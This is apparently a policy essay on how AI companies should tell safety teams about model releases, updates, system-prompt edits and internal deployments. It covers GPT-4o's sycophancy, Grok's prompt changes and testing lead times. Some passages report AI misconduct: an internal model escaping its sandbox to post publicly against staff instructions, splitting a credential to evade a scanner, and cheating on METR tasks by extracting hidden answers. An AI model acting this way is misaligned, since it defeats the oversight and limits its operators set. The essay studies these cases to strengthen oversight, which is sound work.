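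OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which it wrote to satisfy new laws. The framework covers models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI will update its report on a model subject to the EU's AI Act if the company has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Further training, a riskier use of the model within OpenAI's systems or a serious incident could all have that effect. OpenAI may also run a lighter evaluation when it releases an updated model, though it promises these only "from time to time".

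OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases a better model every few weeks could use that exception almost continuously.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, relies on periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic introduced these reports in version 3.0 in February and promised one every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which quotes the policy, the reports cover "all publicly deployed models", but they cover internally deployed models only when Anthropic determines that these could pose "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report,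 it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

That duty soon led to a dispute over when a release happens. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* presents evidence that launch partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview well before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. If giving a few partners access counts as releasing the model, the discussion was due earlier. The word "release" may or may not include partner access, and a company should decide which it means before a launch date depends on the answer. Under the illustrative rule above, giving the first outside user access would count as a release.

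The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model get another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach certain thresholds for speeding up AI research.

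All three companies thus count at least some updates and some internal use, but their main test for an update is whether it makes the model more capable. An update can make a model worse for its users without making it more capable, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with people far too readily. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. ("Sycophancy" is the researchers' word for a model's tendency to tell people what they want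 to hear.)

The update had gone through OpenAI's normal checks, including safety evaluations. It did well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly uneasy about its tone, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, so it had no poor score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

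OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but this work was not yet part of the deployment process. These researchers might have recognized what the testers had noticed, but the process did not connect the two groups. It is unclear whether the researchers knew about the update. People responsible for safety checks did have access to the model, so the problem was not simply that safety staff hadn't been told about it.

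Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when it had no clear measurement of them. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and invite some users to try updates early. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

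A reporting rule based on capability would probably have missed this update. The illustrative rule's question about changes to behaviour would have caught it, because OpenAI had trained the model further and added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The notice should mention such a change, because a specialist who reads "we now reward answers that users like" has a decent chance of guessing what might go wrong.

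### The changes to Grok's instructions

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without any training by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. An employee can do this in minutes.

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI reversed it.

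On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

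xAI's own statements are the only evidence outsiders have that nobody had authorized these changes, and the company did not name the person responsible for the change in May. If its account is right, a better reporting rule would not have stopped that person, who ignored an existing review requirement. But such a rule might have helped in February, when the employee, according to Babuschkin, thought the change would be an improvement. Many people would not think of editing a paragraph of text as a release, so the rule should mention system prompts explicitly.

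xAI had another serious failure in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company blamed an update to code outside the model that had exposed the chatbot to old instructions for 16 hours. It did not describe that update as unauthorized, so even a change made by someone with every right to make it can do this sort of harm.

### Small changes that add up

In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but might together have made the model sycophantic. Any rule that exempts small changes could miss this kind of combined effect.

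For example, a company might measure how often its chatbot gives harmful answers in a standard test, and require staff to report any update that raises this rate by more than 5% (in relative terms, so from 100 harmful answers to more than 105). If the product team ships five updates that each raise the rate by 3%, none of them passes the threshold, so the safety team doesn't hear about any of them. But the increases compound, and after five updates the rate is about 16% higher than it was originally (1.03⁵ ≈ 1.159).

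The company can fix this by comparing each update with the last version the safety team reviewed instead of the version just before it. The second update then brings the total to 6.1% and requires a report. If the safety team reviews that version, it becomes the new point of comparison.

| Update | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the original version | Rise since the last reviewed version |
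|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3% | 6.1% | 6.1%: report and review |
| 3 | 3% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3% | 12.6% | 6.1%: report and review |
| 5 | 3% | 15.9% | 3.0% |

The total increase is the same, but the safety team now has two chances to object to it. OpenAI's governance framework uses this kind of comparison for its published reports, based on whether capabilities have materially changed "since the last update" of the report.

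A threshold works only for things the company measures. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so no threshold would have triggered a report about GPT-4o. Test scores also vary from run to run, so a rise of 3% may be noise. A company can allow for both problems by requiring a new assessment after a certain number of updates or months, regardless of the scores.

### Models that only the company's staff can use

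The illustrative rule counts a company's own staff as users, even when no customer has access to the model, because staff often get a model before all the safety work is complete and use it on the company's own systems. 日本時事新聞 reported that when OpenAI moves a model from research to ordinary internal use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk.

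In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued for controls at this stage, before most of the evidence was available. They worry mainly that a company might use a highly advanced model to automate AI research without realizing that the model is "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could influence later systems. They also fear that internal use could give a company great power without anyone outside noticing.

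"AI Behind Closed Doors" recommends that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test models for scheming before using them internally. Companies should decide who may use which model and for what purpose. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise internal deployments, and selected staff and government agencies would receive a system card before each one. The paper also recommends that companies and governments prepare joint emergency plans. Most of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, so they had a professional interest in the subject. The proposals cover only highly advanced systems. A board and a special system card are easier to justify for those systems than for a small internal tool. Notifying the safety team takes much less work and can cover both advanced systems and small tools.

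OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provided some of the missing evidence. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff a model that could work on its own for very long periods. One of its tasks was a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but it instead followed the competition's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment that blocked its outside access, and then posted the results.

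OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. So a model in internal use affected the public in a way OpenAI could not undo. In another case, the model split a login credential into two pieces to get it past a credential scanner, then reassembled it later. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this sort of behaviour. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish. It then restored limited access.

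OpenAI concludes that limited, monitored use is valuable because it exposes problems that tests miss. This is a good reason not to make internal access too difficult. It also means that safety staff have to know when internal use begins, so that someone is watching when the problems appear.

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview. It made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. The model's system card describes the alignment assessment Anthropic carried out before this step. The company had also introduced a 24-hour review, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Yet the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved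 earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considers the final model greatly improved. A single notice on the first day of internal use would therefore not have been enough. The safety team also needs to hear when staff get a new version, when more of them get access and when the model gets new tools.

By November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes these as separate stages with different safeguards. Reviews between stages are useful, but they do not cover changes made within a stage. An engineer who connects an internal agent to the company's payment system has not moved the model to a new stage, so the rule still needs its question about tools.

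Some risks arise before release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was being tested at the time, so a rule limited to releases would not have covered it. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company can cover some of these risks by applying the questions about tools and safeguards to models still in training or testing.

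### Will the safety team drown in notices?

A rule this broad will produce a lot of notices, most of them about harmless changes. It could then fail because the safety team stops reading the notices carefully, or because product teams come to resent the form and fill it in carelessly.

The rule should require a short notice for everything it covers and a full review for only a few releases. A notice can be a few lines stating what is changing, who will get it and when, which of the five questions were answered yes, and whom to contact.

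Some invented but plausible figures illustrate the workload. If a company makes 200 reportable changes a week and a safety specialist spends two minutes reading each notice, the reading takes six hours and forty minutes. Half-hour conversations about ten of the changes add another five hours, so one person can do both in about a day and a half. Reviewing each change for a full day would require 40 people working full time.

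The safety team then has to choose what to review. It could always review certain combinations, such as a loosened safeguard on a public product, and review a random sample of the rest. If fifty reported changes of one type in a row turn out to be harmless, it can exempt that type from reporting for six months and then check again. Because the safety team grants the exemption, the product team cannot decide for itself that its change is too small to report.

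A product team may try dozens of slightly different prompts in a day, so one notice can cover a whole series of experiments if it states the maximum number of users, the end date and what the team may vary. The team has to send another notice before it goes beyond those limits.

The objection still partly holds at a small company, where the safety team may be two people with other work to do. They will miss things even if they receive every notice. But they can choose what to look at, and if they choose badly, they can check the notices later for what they overlooked.

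## Making the notice automatic: release registers, checklists and software controls

Even with a good reporting rule, the product manager must realize that the rule applies, find the right address and send the notice, usually in the busiest week of the project. Some managers will forget, and a few will deliberately not send it. A company can depend less on them by building the notice into steps that the release needs anyway, such as switching on a feature or giving a customer access to a model.

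### The release register

A release register is a single list of planned and completed releases that the safety team can read. The reporting rule decides what goes into it. This invented entry is for the chatbot's memory feature:

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and date | 2417, Monday 2 March | Software |
| What will change | The chatbot can draw on a user's earlier conversations | Product manager |
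| Who gets it | 2% of paying users, then all of them | Product manager |
| Planned date | Thursday 19 March | Product manager |
| Reporting questions answered "yes" | Changed behaviour; access to new data | Product manager |
| Technical details | Model version, system prompt version, name of the switch | Software |
| Contacts | The product manager and a deputy | Product manager |
| Status | Planned, live or withdrawn | Software |

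The company's tools should create the register entry when someone first sets up a switch for the feature, starts a fine-tuning run or requests access for a partner. At that point the tools already have the person's name, the time and the model, so the manager only has to add a few lines. If the company relies on managers to open the register themselves, they can forget to do it as easily as they forgot to send the email.

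Everyone on the safety team needs to be able to read the register, and there is a good case for letting all employees read it, because a colleague may notice that an entry is wrong or missing. Some entries have to stay confidential, for instance when they concern an unannounced partnership or a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. Most readers could then see only an entry number and a contact, while at least two named people in safety see the rest. (If it is only one person, that person will sooner or later be on holiday.)

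The register also has to send messages, because the safety team may not open it. The team should get one for each new entry, and another whenever the release date changes or the number of users goes up.

Large US banks keep similar lists of the statistical models they use, for example to decide who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), in April to replace guidance from 2011. The regulators call it "common industry practice" to keep comprehensive information on models "under development or in use", but they set no enforceable standard and will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They also leave out generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other regulators,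 announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use such systems.

AI companies could still borrow two ideas from the banks. The inventory includes models under development, so a model is on the list before anyone uses it. The regulators also suggest that banks identify even the models they consider too minor for close oversight, and watch for conditions that would make them important. An AI company could likewise keep each small trial on the register, with the number of users at which it would need a full review.

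The weakness of any register is that it can look complete when it isn't. A safety specialist who sees 200 entries can't tell from them that there should have been 203. A later section covers finding missing entries.

### Google's launch checklist

Google was managing frequent launches long before it had a chatbot. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large online services running, defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. By that definition, Google sometimes had 70 launches in a week. In 2004 it set up a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers. They audited new products, acted as a link between the teams working on a launch, and signed off on launches they judged safe, which mainly meant that the servers could handle them.

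The engineers worked from a checklist that paired questions with actions. For example, developers had to set up backups if their service would store data permanently, and limit how much each user could do if users might abuse it. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, the original version from about 2005, covers bandwidth, storage and machine failures at length. The list kept growing, and at one point adding a question required a vice president's approval. Later the team wanted a justification for every question, ideally a previous launch disaster. Google eventually turned the checklist into a self-service tool that other teams reused, according to *Reliable Launches at Scale*, a talk by a Google engineer (Kirsch, 2017).

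One launch engineer took 350 launches through the checklist in three and a half years, or about two a week. The team averaged five people in that period and handled more than 1,500 launches, according to Google. At two launches per engineer per week, a company with 200 reportable changes a week would need 100 launch engineers.

To cope, Google sorted launches by risk. A launch that involved no new server programs and increased traffic by less than 10% counted as low-risk and got an almost trivial checklist. By 2008, about 30% of reviews fell into this category. The test makes sense for preventing outages, but an AI safety team could not copy it, because editing a chatbot's system prompt requires no new server program and may add no traffic. The edit that made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations would probably have passed as low-risk.

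Several Google products also had feature flags, software switches that let engineers turn a feature on for a limited group of users, usually between 1% and 10%, and turn it off immediately if something broke. Google made the software robust enough that most uses would not involve a launch engineer. Again, this is reasonable if the worst outcome is a broken page, but 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been about 50 million people. Notice is easiest to automate for releases that use flags, because the software already records what is being switched on and for how many people, so it can fill in most of the register entry.

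Google admits that engineers tended to sidestep steps in the process that they found too burdensome, especially when they were already rushing to finish, and that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service there "had become a legend". The company has presumably changed a good deal since then, and Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book that contains the chapter, now has a completely rewritten edition.

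A checklist built from past disasters can leave out a risk that specialists know about but that hasn't yet caused one. Researchers had described sycophancy well before April 2025, yet OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not measure it. A checklist also has no effect until a team starts filling it in. And the people who maintain it will ask about what they are responsible for. Google's launch engineers were responsible for reliability, and the company had been running launch reviews for it for almost two decades when two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that most of its ethics reviews were practically voluntary.

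### Meta's questionnaire

Meta went further and planned to have software judge the answers. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the company to assess the privacy risks of product updates, as Ha (2025) noted in *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments*. Human reviewers used to carry out almost all of these assessments and also did Meta's "integrity" reviews, which deal with problems such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. But according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), the company would soon automate up to 90% of all its risk assessments.

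Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies the risks and sets requirements for dealing with them. Before the launch, the product team itself verifies that it has met the requirements.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". It also said that products in the European Union would keep a separate review process, The Decoder reported. According to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both may be true, since many decisions in sensitive areas are low-risk. But much then depends on how the system identifies those decisions, and it relies only on the product team's answers.

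Automated review can keep specialists informed if the system copies every questionnaire to them. They may learn about more projects than when they reviewed each one by hand. If the system sends them only the cases it flags as difficult, they won't hear about projects it wrongly clears. It is unclear which approach Meta chose. The system should also save every version of a team's answers, because a team that dislikes its list of requirements could otherwise soften its answers and resubmit the form.

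### Blocking a release that has no entry

A company can go one step further and make its software refuse any release that is not on the register. The control belongs in the tools that actually give people access to a model or change how it behaves. It could work like this:

1. An engineer asks the tool to switch on the memory feature for 2% of paying users and attaches the number of the register entry.
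2. The tool looks up the entry. If there is none, it refuses the request and offers to create one.
3. The tool compares the request with the entry. It refuses if the model version is different, if the request covers more users than the entry allows, or if a trial's end date has passed.
4. If everything matches, the tool switches the feature on, marks the entry as live and tells the safety team.

This release gate checks only that the safety team has been notified. The team doesn't have to approve the release, or even reply. A company that also wants approval for certain releases can have the same tool check for a signature.

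Engineers need a way to bypass the control in an emergency. They could type in a reason and go ahead, while the tool creates the entry and alerts whoever is on call in safety. The control should never delay a withdrawal, such as OpenAI's removal of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A release can still bypass the tool. An engineer with direct server access may be able to edit a system prompt by hand, and a researcher can copy a model's files to a partner. The company can close some of these routes, though probably not all, by limiting who has such access and by applying the same check to file transfers and to the lists of people allowed to use each model. The engineers who maintain the control can also switch it off, so any change to it should trigger a notice.

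Features that ship before anyone can use them are a less obvious gap. Google describes putting the code for a new function into an app in advance and activating it later from its own servers. A control that checks only new code would record a harmless update when the code ships and nothing when someone turns the function on, so it has to check activations too.

The software also cannot check whether an entry is honest. A manager who writes "minor improvements to memory" gets the same approval as one who explains that the chatbot will now remember what users say about their health. The entry does at least give the safety team the name of someone to ask.

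### One central team or specialists in every product team

A company that automates release notices still has to decide who receives them. A central safety team gives product managers one place to send them. It also sees different releases together, so it may spot two changes that are harmless separately but cause problems in combination. Google kept its launch engineers in one group for similar reasons. They had experience across almost all its products and could mediate impartially between teams.

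Specialists who work inside the product teams may hear of a plan when someone first mentions it over lunch, weeks before anyone creates a register entry. But they work to the same launch date as the team and perhaps report to the same manager, so they may find it awkward to raise a problem.

OpenAI moved some way towards the second arrangement in the summer of 2026, although people disagree about how far. In July Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took on a new role in charge of both research and safety (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) carries a correction and an apology,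 and reports that the only change was that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had left that post. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

OpenAI divided the work by subject, which nobody disputes. Its spokesperson listed research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. People disagree largely about whether this group is still a team.

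The Next Web worried that no single team now had the whole picture. That may be too pessimistic, because everyone on the spokesperson's list has the same boss. The Next Web also gave the case for the change, which is that a central team can end up filing warnings and forgetting them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can act on them. Greg Brockman similarly promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI's earlier arrangements had not kept everyone informed either. In 2025 a former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures there were "very siloed", and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

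Dividing the work by subject can lead each specialist to assume that another is handling a release. Suppose a product manager wants to connect an AI agent to the robots in a customer's biology laboratory. The biology lead may see this as a computer access question and leave it to the cybersecurity lead, who leaves it to the biology lead. With a shared register, both leads get the entry, and a person on duty assigns it to one of them by the next working day. A company that does this can probably put its specialists wherever they work best, as long as somebody outside the product teams reads the whole register.

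### Do gates make releases safer?

Many software engineers would object that gates slow everyone down without preventing failures, and they can cite research. The best-known study is *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, by DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group in Google's cloud business. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people that year, most of them engineers or managers in the technology industry.

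The survey asked how often the respondent's organization released changes to its main application, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly service recovered after a failure, and what percentage of changes failed and needed fixing. DORA used the answers to sort respondents into four groups. The "elite" group, 20% of respondents, released changes several times a day, and at most 15% of those changes failed. The "low" group, 12% of respondents, released changes between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of them failed.

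Some organizations required an outside body to approve significant changes, either a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that meets to consider proposed changes). Respondents from these organizations were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. It did find support for the idea that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail.

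Earlier surveys gave a similar result. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by a company that sells deployment software, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which analysed DORA's data from 2014 to 2017. Outside approval went with slower releases and slower recovery, and "had no correlation with change fail rate". (A sentence in the 2019 report, read literally, has earlier research linking heavy approval to fewer failures. It is probably a slip.)

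The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against committee approval than it seems, because two of DORA's four measures are about speed. An organization that makes changes wait for a committee will almost by definition be slower, and that alone pushes it towards the low-performing group.

The result on failure rates doesn't have this problem, but it could reflect which firms adopt approvals. DORA itself observes that organizations often add them after releases go wrong. If the firms with the most fragile software are the ones that set up approval boards, the boards could be preventing some failures and a survey would still show no benefit.

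Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019, according to King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major ones led to an incident. For emergency changes, which firms have to make in a hurry, the rate was slightly below average at 1.5%. The boards seemed rather ineffective, since they approved over 90% of the major changes that the FCA examined, and at some firms they rejected none all year (HSF Kramer, 2021).

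But a high approval rate could also mean that teams prepare more carefully when they know a board will look at their work. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had higher success rates, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. This is also only a correlation, and older arrangements may simply be a sign of a better-run firm. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the regulator suggested that the boards worked more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. By that comparison, a board needs to know about every change, even if it doesn't inspect the quality of each one.

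### Why the objection has less force against notice

These studies are good evidence against sending every change to a committee. They are harder to apply to AI safety because they measure ordinary software failures. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and someone has to repair or reverse it. By that definition, the GPT-4o update that encouraged people's impulsive actions counts as one failed change, the same as an update that breaks the login page. A model that gives someone useful help with a weapon might not count, because the service would be working normally. Recovering quickly also helps less when the harm is permanent.

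The studies don't show whether a safety review of a new model works, but they do give a company reason to reserve approval for a small number of releases. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on *Accelerate*, reports that the book found no significant link, good or bad, between performance and a rule that only high-risk changes need approval.

DORA's advice also favors notice much more than approval. Its guidance on change approval recommends that teammates review each other's changes, with automated tests to catch mistakes. But it keeps a "vital role" for change advisory boards, which includes notifying teams and coordinating between them. DORA considers boards good at telling people about changes but bad at judging them, because their members are too far from the work. It even suggests automatically blocking changes that would raise computing costs above a set limit,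 whether or not a colleague has approved them.

Registering a change takes far less time than waiting for approval. Suppose each register entry takes five minutes at the invented company with 200 reportable changes a week. The product teams would together spend 16 hours and 40 minutes a week on entries, and no release would have to wait for an answer. If every change instead needed an approval that took two working days, the company would add 400 working days of waiting each week, spread over its projects. Teams could do other work during some of that time, but product managers would certainly notice the delays.

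There seems to be no comparable study of notice on its own, so the case for it rests on the small burden it imposes and on the failures described earlier. That burden could also grow. Once a safety specialist has received an entry, a cautious manager may wait for a reply before launching, and after a few months everyone may believe that a reply is compulsory. The company would then have an approval process that nobody decided to create. To help prevent this, the tool can display a message whenever it accepts an entry that needs no approval, telling the team that they may go ahead on the planned date unless someone in safety contacts them first.

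## Giving notice early enough for a review to matter

Suppose the product manager had created the register entry for the chatbot's memory feature on Wednesday 18 March, the day before the launch, instead of on 2 March. The software would still have accepted the entry and notified the safety team. A specialist might have spent that afternoon testing the feature and found that it sometimes brings up a user's health problems in unrelated conversations. By then, the company would have briefed journalists, promised the feature to a large customer and arranged extra support staff for Thursday. Two weeks earlier, the specialist could have requested a fix routinely, but at this stage they would have had to ask an executive to cancel these plans on the evidence of one afternoon's testing.

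Lead time is the time between the safety team's first notice of a release and the planned release date. The lead time needed depends on how long the review takes and on when the team gets something to test, which can be long after the notice.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

The launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a July 2024 Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the framework's tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers squeezed the tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the model before the testing began.

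OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch was stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week was enough to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed".

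The representative had seen in April that time would be tight, and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on the results, that the group would have little time to study them.

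The team had weeks of notice but only about a week with the model. The fallback plan was sensible because it let the leaders keep their date without having to release a model that had failed. The party suggests that the leaders regarded the date as settled, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, since many employees expected the model to pass. Nobody has shown that the tests missed a dangerous capability.

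The single week also covered only the tests for catastrophic harm. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes OpenAI's statement that red teamers had versions of the model from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. The representative recalled the team saying, "Let's not do it again," and Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

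### How long testers have had since then

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days instead of months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with newer models, and one of them called this "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to a source quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

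Unlike testers who had only days, METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for three weeks that spring, but it still called this "a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would get higher scores from the models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

Companies publish little about how long their own safety teams get to review a release, so most figures concern outside testers. The table uses some of the figures that miclchen collected with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked.

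| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
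| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, and other testers had the short periods in 2026. Apollo Research also had early access to Opus 4.6, but evidently not for long enough. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), outside testers said they sometimes got days instead of weeks to test a model, and often had to share a single connection to it, with a cap on its use. Testers have an interest in asking for more access, but they also depend on the companies' goodwill, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out, so they may well complain less in public than in private. OpenAI notes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent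 tests of early model versions since GPT-4.

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers given one to three weeks can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. A company's own safety team has better access and can prepare in advance, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4o, but it would have much the same problems with an unfamiliar kind of model.

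### Working back from the release date

A company can set a minimum lead time by starting at the release date and subtracting each step of the review. These invented figures are for the memory feature:

| Step, from last to first | Working days | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Release | – | Thursday 19 March |
| Decide whether to release | 1 | 18 March |
| Retest | 2 | 16–17 March |
| Fix what the tests found | 3 | 11–13 March |
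| Analyse the results | 2 | 9–10 March |
| Test | 4 | 3–6 March |
| Assign a reviewer and set up the tests | 1 | Monday 2 March |

The review takes 13 working days, so the entry created on 2 March left just enough time. A schedule without the fix and the retest would be a week shorter, but it would work only if the tests found nothing to fix.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows why the retest matters. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so it could not tell whether the fix had worked.

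Reviewers need time for analysis as well as testing, because results can be hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

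A new frontier model needs longer notice. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. With 20 days of testing instead of four, the schedule above would take 29 working days, or nearly six weeks.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long tests take up the company's staff time, may delay the release, and may produce results for a version that the company has since changed a great deal. Anthropic dealt with the last problem in its biological and chemical weapons tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by running the slow ones, such as trials of how much the model helps people, on an earlier version. It ran the automated tests on several versions, including the final one, and compared the scores to check that the earlier version was about as capable as the final one.

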